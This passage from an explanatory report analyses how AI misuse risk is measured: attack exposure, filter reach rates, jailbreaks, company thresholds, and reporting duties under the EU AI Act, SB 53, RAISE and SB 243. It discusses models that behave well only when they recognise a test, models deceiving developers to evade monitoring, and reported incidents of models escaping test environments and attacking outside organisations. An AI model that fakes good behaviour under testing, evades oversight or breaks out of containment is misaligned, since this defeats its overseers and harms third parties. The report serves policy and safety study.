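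Clymer and colleagues describe two reasons good test results may not hold in use. In a *distribution shift*, the conditions in use differ from those in the tests, for instance because thousands of users together spend far more effort on attacks than the testers did. A *black swan* is an input too rare to appear in the tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose one input in 10,000 always makes the model misbehave. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will include no such input, but about two would be expected among the 20,000 inputs in a year. Two failures would be within a limit of 20 fraudulent orders, but would be too many for a limit on catastrophes if each could cause one.

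Errors by the judge matter less, provided that the company knows about them. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 20 to 25. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test is a much bigger problem, because the company cannot calculate a correction. The 2025 example case covers this in a separate sub-claim, which Clymer and colleagues support partly by arguing that models did not yet seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer would have to re-examine that argument for each new model.

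The premises can also change together. When attackers find a method that works, they share it, so a rise in susceptibility leads to more attempts. Multiplying last year's attempts by this year's susceptibility would then underestimate the harm.

### Comparing companies by expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar multiplication to compare the safety policies of AI companies. For each way of attacking, expected yearly harm is

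*N* × *P* × *h*,

the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm when one does. They add up the results and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They then multiply by an "exposure scalar", which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, usually lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. This describes access to the model, not the number of harmful inputs that reach it.

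Companies use different kinds of threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold is outcome-based, and a model meets it by giving enough help with major attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. OpenAI's thresholds are capability-based, meaning they depend on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

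The difference had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High risk and added safeguards under its policy. Claude Mythos Preview did not trigger a comparable step under Anthropic's policy, even though it completed the attack more often, but Anthropic may still have taken precautions.

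Outsiders can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold before anyone is hurt. An outcome-based threshold is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each, which nobody can observe before release. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer still has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before it releases a model with High capability, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. Judging safeguards takes evidence about how often attacks get through and what the model does when they succeed.

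Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose has a lower end above zero after a single success, so one lucky run would still be enough. Ten failures with no successes would not show that a model is safe, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%.

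They estimate that public access to a model of Mythos Preview's ability would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, which they put at roughly $500 billion without AI. To keep the addition below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They stress that the inputs are mostly their own assumptions, and they make a strong claim only about public access. In that case, the addition would exceed $1 billion even if the starting cost were just $100 billion. However, the assumed effect of AI on attackers is also uncertain, and varying the starting cost does not test it. The main estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. When they assumed that defence cancels three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the estimate fell to about $31 billion.

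They decline to give a number for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to check estimates against data, but modern records contain almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so researchers cannot observe any of the three factors. There are hardly any attempts, nobody has measured how often the whole process succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

Tests of models fill only part of this gap. An attacker has to get through several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If AI raises the chance at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles, whereas raising the chance at another stage from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information, where models already do well, but the stages that depend on physical work and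 practical skill are probably the bottleneck. Those stages are getting easier as AI systems learn to design biological molecules and automate laboratory work.

Trials in which people use a model for more of the process have given unclear results. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but testers judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing test covers the whole process, has been validated by several groups and still leaves room for models to score higher. Experts can estimate the missing probabilities, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks. A safety case that gave an expected number of deaths per year would look more precise than the evidence allows.

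### Results with and without safeguards

The bound in the worked example requires separate figures for the filter's reach rate and the model's susceptibility. Companies often publish only one figure, and very different systems can have the same one. Suppose three systems each fulfil 1% of harmful requests in a test of the finished product.

| | Version trained never to refuse | Released model, filters off | Finished product |
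|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Fragile model behind a filter | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| Model that lacks the skill | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If someone bypasses the filter, the second system becomes fifty times as dangerous. The third system is safe only until a successor acquires the skill it lacks.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues that companies should report results both before and after they add safety measures. The earlier results show what could happen if the measures fail or someone steals the unprotected model, and the later ones show whether the measures work. In their survey of developers, most reported only one set.

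They illustrated the point with four models that are now old. They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

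GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only knowledge is measured, while measuring only compliance makes o1 look much like the two less knowledgeable models. The comparison is rough, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safety measures and used the chemistry questions as a substitute. They describe their work as a demonstration, not a formal evaluation.

Two results, one before safety measures and one after, are still not enough to tell a robust model from a fragile one behind a filter, because "before" usually means before the developer either trains the model to refuse or adds filters. The first two systems in the invented table both go from 80% to 1%, and only the middle column, measured with the released model's filters switched off, separates them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute says that independent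 evaluators need a version trained only to be helpful, the version the company will release, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. That access is enough to measure all three columns.

Developers may not want to publish exactly how dangerous an unprotected model is, since this could help thieves decide which model to steal. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, and give government institutes access to the unprotected version.

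Bowen and colleagues also criticised safety cases on the grounds that a developer could make one convincing argument, either before or after safety measures are applied, and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads the method, since safety engineers keep revising a case until the system goes out of use. Some AI safety cases could still have the weakness that Bowen and colleagues describe. A developer that shows a model lacks a dangerous skill doesn't need to test the safeguards for that release, so it may have no evidence about them when the next model acquires the skill.

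### Outcomes, exposure or both

A developer could base its safety case on outcomes alone by testing the assembled system, which avoids any error from multiplying separate rates. But to support a limit of 20 fraudulent orders from a million attempts, the company would need 150,000 tests without a failure. If it measured the filter separately, it would still have to write about 150,000 attacks to find 3,000 that pass, but only those 3,000 would have to be run through the model and judged, which are usually the expensive steps. Test outcomes also can't give a yearly figure without an estimate of the number of attempts, which is an exposure metric.

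Real-world outcomes would give stronger evidence, but only after people had been harmed. To measure payment fraud, a company could release the assistant to a few customers with low payment limits and count the losses, but nobody could run a similar trial for biological weapons.

When failures are too rare or too grave to observe, relying on exposure instead is defensible if the developer assumes that every harmful input that gets through causes harm. Under that assumption, a limit of 20 harmful outputs per million attempts requires a filter that misses no more than 20 of the million. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested the Jev filter, which missed 3 of the 520 prompts in its easier test set, a rate nearly 300 times too high. Even 20 misses would be far too many if the harm were catastrophic, so exposure evidence would have to be strongest where the harm is gravest. Evidence that the model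 lacks the skill needed to cause the harm is a better substitute. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained models on data that excluded certain biology. If a model has the skill and nobody can measure the remaining risk, the developer can still restrict who uses it.

Requiring both kinds of evidence is the most reasonable rule for frequent, measurable harms such as payment fraud. The company can use exposure evidence to predict how many harmful inputs to expect and choose which ones to test, and behaviour tests to see what the model does with them. The rule needs an exception for models that anyone can download. Users can run such a model without a filter, so the developer has to assume a reach rate of 100%. Users can also train away the model's refusals, so the main evidence has to be its capabilities.

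Feakins and colleagues would add evidence from the model's development. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, when developers could also document how they chose the training data or changed the training method to limit dangerous skills. Engineers can calculate the load on an aircraft's wing but cannot yet derive a language model's behaviour from its design, so AI safety cases have to rely more on tests. But evidence about design can support claims that are hard to establish through testing, such as the claim that a model never learned a dangerous subject.

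### When to review the case after release

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes regular reassessment part of the safety case. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work and plan how to reassess them before deciding whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. In the payment example, each premise suggests something to monitor.

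| What the company monitors | Premise at risk | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful inputs that reach the model | Attempts, reach rate | More than 20,000 a year, or a sudden unexplained fall in flagged inputs |
| A sample of inputs that got past the filter | Susceptibility | A kind of attack that the tests did not include |
| Continuing tests of the model | Susceptibility | One failure in 3,000, which raises the limit from 20 to about 32 |
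| Time the red team needs to succeed | Reach rate, susceptibility | A method that works on most requests |
| The assistant's tools and payment limits | Effect, severity | Any new tool or higher limit |
| Losses that customers report | All five | Two in a year |

A fall in flagged inputs should lead to a review because the filter may have become worse at recognising attacks. Updates to the model or the filter should also lead to a review, even if no metric has changed yet.

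The threshold can be as low as two reported losses a year because few reports are expected if the safety case is right. In that case, there are at most eight losses a year on average, and if only about one victim in twenty complains, the company should expect no more than 0.4 complaints a year. At that rate, two or more complaints would occur by chance in only about 6% of years. Three or more would be strong evidence that at least one premise is wrong.

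Some reasons for a review come from outside the company. The AI Security Institute mentions new agent frameworks (software that lets a model use tools) and newly discovered ways around safeguards, since either can change what users can do with an unchanged model. In the 2025 example case, the red team therefore keeps working after release, searches the internet for new methods and can buy them on black markets. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds and to have the power to revoke approval if it doesn't.

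How quickly the company has to react depends on how fast the harm happens. Clymer and colleagues allow a month, which they call arbitrary. They simulated a *universal jailbreak*, a simple method that gets past the safeguards for any request, suddenly appearing. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because a novice needs weeks or months to do serious harm even with the assistant's help.

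A month would be far too long for the payment assistant. About 55 harmful inputs get past its filter each day. If a new attack made the model obey half of them, the assistant would use up the year's allowance of 20 fraudulent orders in about 18 hours. The company would need an automatic response, such as a hold on payments to new accounts whenever their number jumps, because losses would mount before staff could complete a review.

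## Which metrics laws and regulators use

If a new attack made the payment assistant send money to fraudsters, the assistant's maker would probably not have to report it under any of the main AI laws, although banking or privacy rules might apply. The AI laws mostly require reports of severe harm, and losses of €4,000 each are too small. The same laws also contain *process rules*, which require a company to take steps such as testing its models and publishing the results, without setting a figure it has to reach.

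### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Under Article 73, serious incidents with high-risk systems must be reported to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

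A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is essentially a harm metric, and it doesn't count near misses. The third item is a partial exception, because a hiring system can discriminate illegally without injuring anyone.

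Mengesha and colleagues criticise the definition for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. They also note that the reports go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The EU could therefore receive hundreds of reports without producing a total or a rate.

Other duties apply before any incident occurs. Article 55 requires developers to test systemic-risk models, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce their risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks. Article 72 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a similar provision for systemic-risk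 models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies how to analyse the data. One company could track attacks that pass its filter while another tracks complaints per million queries, and nobody could compare their results.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 will cover few systems.

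### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

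The words "single incident" can exclude large losses that build up from many small ones. If agents based on one model made 500,000 fraudulent payments of $4,000 each, the losses would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat them as 500,000 small incidents. Anterola and colleagues estimated how much public access to a highly capable model would add to the yearly cost of cybercrime, using the law's $1 billion as a benchmark. They acknowledge that the law's figure is for one incident and theirs is for a year.

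Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

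The first three kinds require actual harm. On a plain reading, a developer doesn't have to report that a thief has copied its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. Nor does it have to report a loss of control that destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody, although it would have to report one that breaks a person's arm. Only the fourth kind is a behaviour metric, so a model can trigger it without harming anyone.

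Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not create a general duty to report near misses.

New York's final law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

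An earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate would have covered many more near misses. It defined safety incidents as certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Under that version, the developer in the theft example would probably have had to report within 72 hours, even if no one had been harmed.

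Both final laws also have process rules that apply whether or not an incident has occurred. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

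### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closer to an exposure-based metric. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

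From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year the "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year. In April 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) gave the same start date. The first reports should therefore cover 2026.

The number of referrals is not an outcome metric, because a referral is an action the chatbot takes, not a harmful result. It isn't quite an exposure metric either, because it leaves out messages the chatbot failed to recognise and includes referrals sent by mistake. The following invented figures show why a rise in referrals is hard to interpret.

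| | Messages that need a referral | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Reported total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| The chatbot recognises more distress | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| The chatbot raises more false alarms | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| The number of users doubles | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

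The second and third rows have the same reported total, but the operator has helped 40,000 more people in one and only annoyed some people in the other. The total also counts notifications rather than people, so one user in a long crisis could account for dozens. A rise in the total would be a reason to ask how many people use the product and how many referrals it misses, but it would not show that more people had died or that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

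The state won't get those answers from the reports. Operators must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, but they may report only the items the law lists, which don't include usage volume. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the resulting measurements aren't among the listed items either.

An earlier version of the bill would have been more informative. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) floor analysis describes a July 2025 text that required counts of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. The first is an exposure metric and the second is close to a behaviour metric. The text also required regular independent audits. TechNet, a trade group, and its allies objected that for general-purpose models the reports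 and audits would add significant costs without much benefit to users. A later analysis for the Legislature lists the referral count instead of these two counts, and the enacted law does not require audits.

### Which duties require harm

| Rule | What companies have to do | What it measures | Does someone have to be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Report serious incidents | Mostly harm | Yes, apart from some breaches of fundamental rights |
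| AI Act, Article 55 | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Behaviour and process | No |
| AI Act, Article 72, and the Code, Measure 3.5 | Monitor systems in use | Largely the company's choice | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, first three kinds of incident | Report them | Harm | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE, deception by a model | Report it | Behaviour | No, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased |
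| SB 53 and RAISE, frameworks and assessments | Publish them or send summaries | Process | No |
| SB 243 | Report the number of crisis referrals | Something close to exposure | No |

A company could comply with every reporting duty in the table without telling a regulator how many attacks reached its model or how often the model followed the attackers' instructions.

### Investigations of behaviour in tests

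In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On July 31, two days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies.

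Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that the office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether a model runs in an environment it cannot escape.

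As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had opened no formal proceedings (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected it to open proceedings in December, or possibly January.

An exposure metric would not have included these incidents if, as it appears, no attacker's input caused them. A count of serious incidents might not have included them either, because it is unclear whether a break-in at a software platform qualifies as "serious harm to property". The AI Office acted because of what the models did, then asked mostly about process. It also asked about outcomes, specifically whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

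It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). Nobody has settled how the Act applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far.

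Research needs some protection because companies that could be fined for whatever their tests reveal would have a reason to run easier tests or disclose less. But this justifies protecting only what a model does inside the test. It doesn't excuse a company that fails to contain the test, and the organisations whose systems were attacked had not agreed to take part.

### What companies gain from each metric

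A company that has to keep its exposure count below a limit can meet it by not looking for harmful inputs. Suppose two companies each let 1,000 harmful inputs through their filters in a year. Reviewers find 900 at one company and 300 at the other, so the company with the worse reviewers appears three times as safe. An auditor could correct for this by secretly adding 400 known harmful inputs to what each company checks. If the reviewers find 360 and 120 of the added inputs, their detection rates are 90% and 30%, and dividing the original counts by those rates gives 1,000 for both companies. The correction works only if the added inputs are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

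The company can also meet the limit by blocking anything suspicious. A regulator could discourage this by requiring the company to report, alongside the exposure count, the share of harmless requests it blocks. Reporting that share would have revealed how often the filter in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment blocked harmless questions.

SB 243 doesn't limit the number of crisis referrals, but it makes the totals public. Operators that fear bad publicity about suicidal users have a reason to refer fewer people. If the public came to see a high total as a sign of care, operators would have a reason to show the hotline to everyone. Test conversations in which an auditor knows the right response would reveal whether an operator refers too few people or too many.

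Reporting harm has a different weakness, because a company can report only the harm it notices. A company that traces half of the 40 serious injuries its product causes reports 20, while a rival that causes 100 and traces 5% reports five. New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder to delay an inconvenient conclusion, but the company still has to learn the facts first. A duty to report must therefore come with a duty to monitor, like the one in Article 72. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents. Employees are another source, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law leaves out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

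A company that finds a harm may dispute its cause. The RAISE Act expressly allows large developers to argue that another person or factor was responsible. That argument is fair in court, but it shouldn't determine whether a case is counted. A regulator could require companies to report every case regardless of fault, as Waymo does with injury crashes. The regulator would then need a comparison group to interpret the total.

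Penalties affect how hard companies look for safety problems. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $15 million for the same company. The EU can also fine companies for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, a lawyer told The Next Web, a technology news site.

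Test scores are easy to improve without improving the model. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 5% of cases, and its developer wants to publish a failure rate of 1% or less. On one test with 100 randomly chosen prompts, the chance of a failure rate that low is about 4%. If the developer runs 20 such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance is about 53%. Registering the test in advance and publishing every result would prevent this selection. The developer could still train the model on similar prompts, so some of the test prompts have to stay secret and change regularly.

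SB 53 does little to prevent lenient testing, because developers choose their own tests and danger thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private tests, so outsiders cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adopts a lenient test pressures competitors to do the same. The common minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose would reduce the advantage of choosing an easy test.

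The EU unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. It can run its own evaluations and request access to models, but a unit of that size can examine only a few closely. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new oversight office, which should help with capacity. The state's incident reports are confidential, so *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Outside researchers will get only anonymised yearly summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

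### Outcome, exposure or process

Anterola and colleagues argue for basing misuse rules on outcomes. They say a regulator can use expected harm to compare companies whose policies use different terms. An outcome rule also lets companies find the cheapest way to reduce harm. Liability works similarly after harm has occurred. For instance, SB 243 lets someone injured by a violation claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

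Expected harm is estimated from rough assumptions, and a company facing a fine could dispute every one of them. Actual harm is firmer evidence and a reasonable basis for rules about injuries and fraud, which happen often enough to count, but not for rules about biological weapons.

Few people argue that regulators should judge companies by exposure alone. The July 2025 version of SB 243, by the California senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, came closest to making exposure central, but it paired exposure with a count of what the chatbot did. Exposure counts are more useful for planning than for judging companies. If the state knew how many people told chatbots about suicidal thoughts, it could decide how many hotline staff to pay for, regardless of which company had the best chatbot.

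California's legislature chose to regulate developers' processes for frontier models. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a first step, in which structured transparency builds the evidence for later regulation. The main advantage of process rules is that they apply before anyone is hurt and don't require a number that nobody can yet estimate. Their weakness is that a developer can publish a careful account of inadequate tests. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this doesn't rule out an honest description of a weak test.

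Independent audits would address part of that weakness. The earlier New York bill required an annual audit and records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat a developer's tests. The final law requires neither, so New York will rely heavily on developers' own accounts and on incident reports, most of which are required only after an injury. Restoring the requirement to report near misses would give the state evidence sooner. It would also produce more reports of events that turn out to be trivial, and regulators would have to judge what counts as "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. Getting evidence sooner seems worth those drawbacks when the harms are as large as the ones these laws cover.

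Congress could change what developers have to report. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, and that California, New York and Illinois would all let developers meet certain state duties by following equivalent federal rules. In California and New York, a federal rule on incident reports qualifies only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter. A federal law that required reports of near misses could therefore replace the state reports, but one that covered only deaths could not, unless Congress also overrode the state laws.
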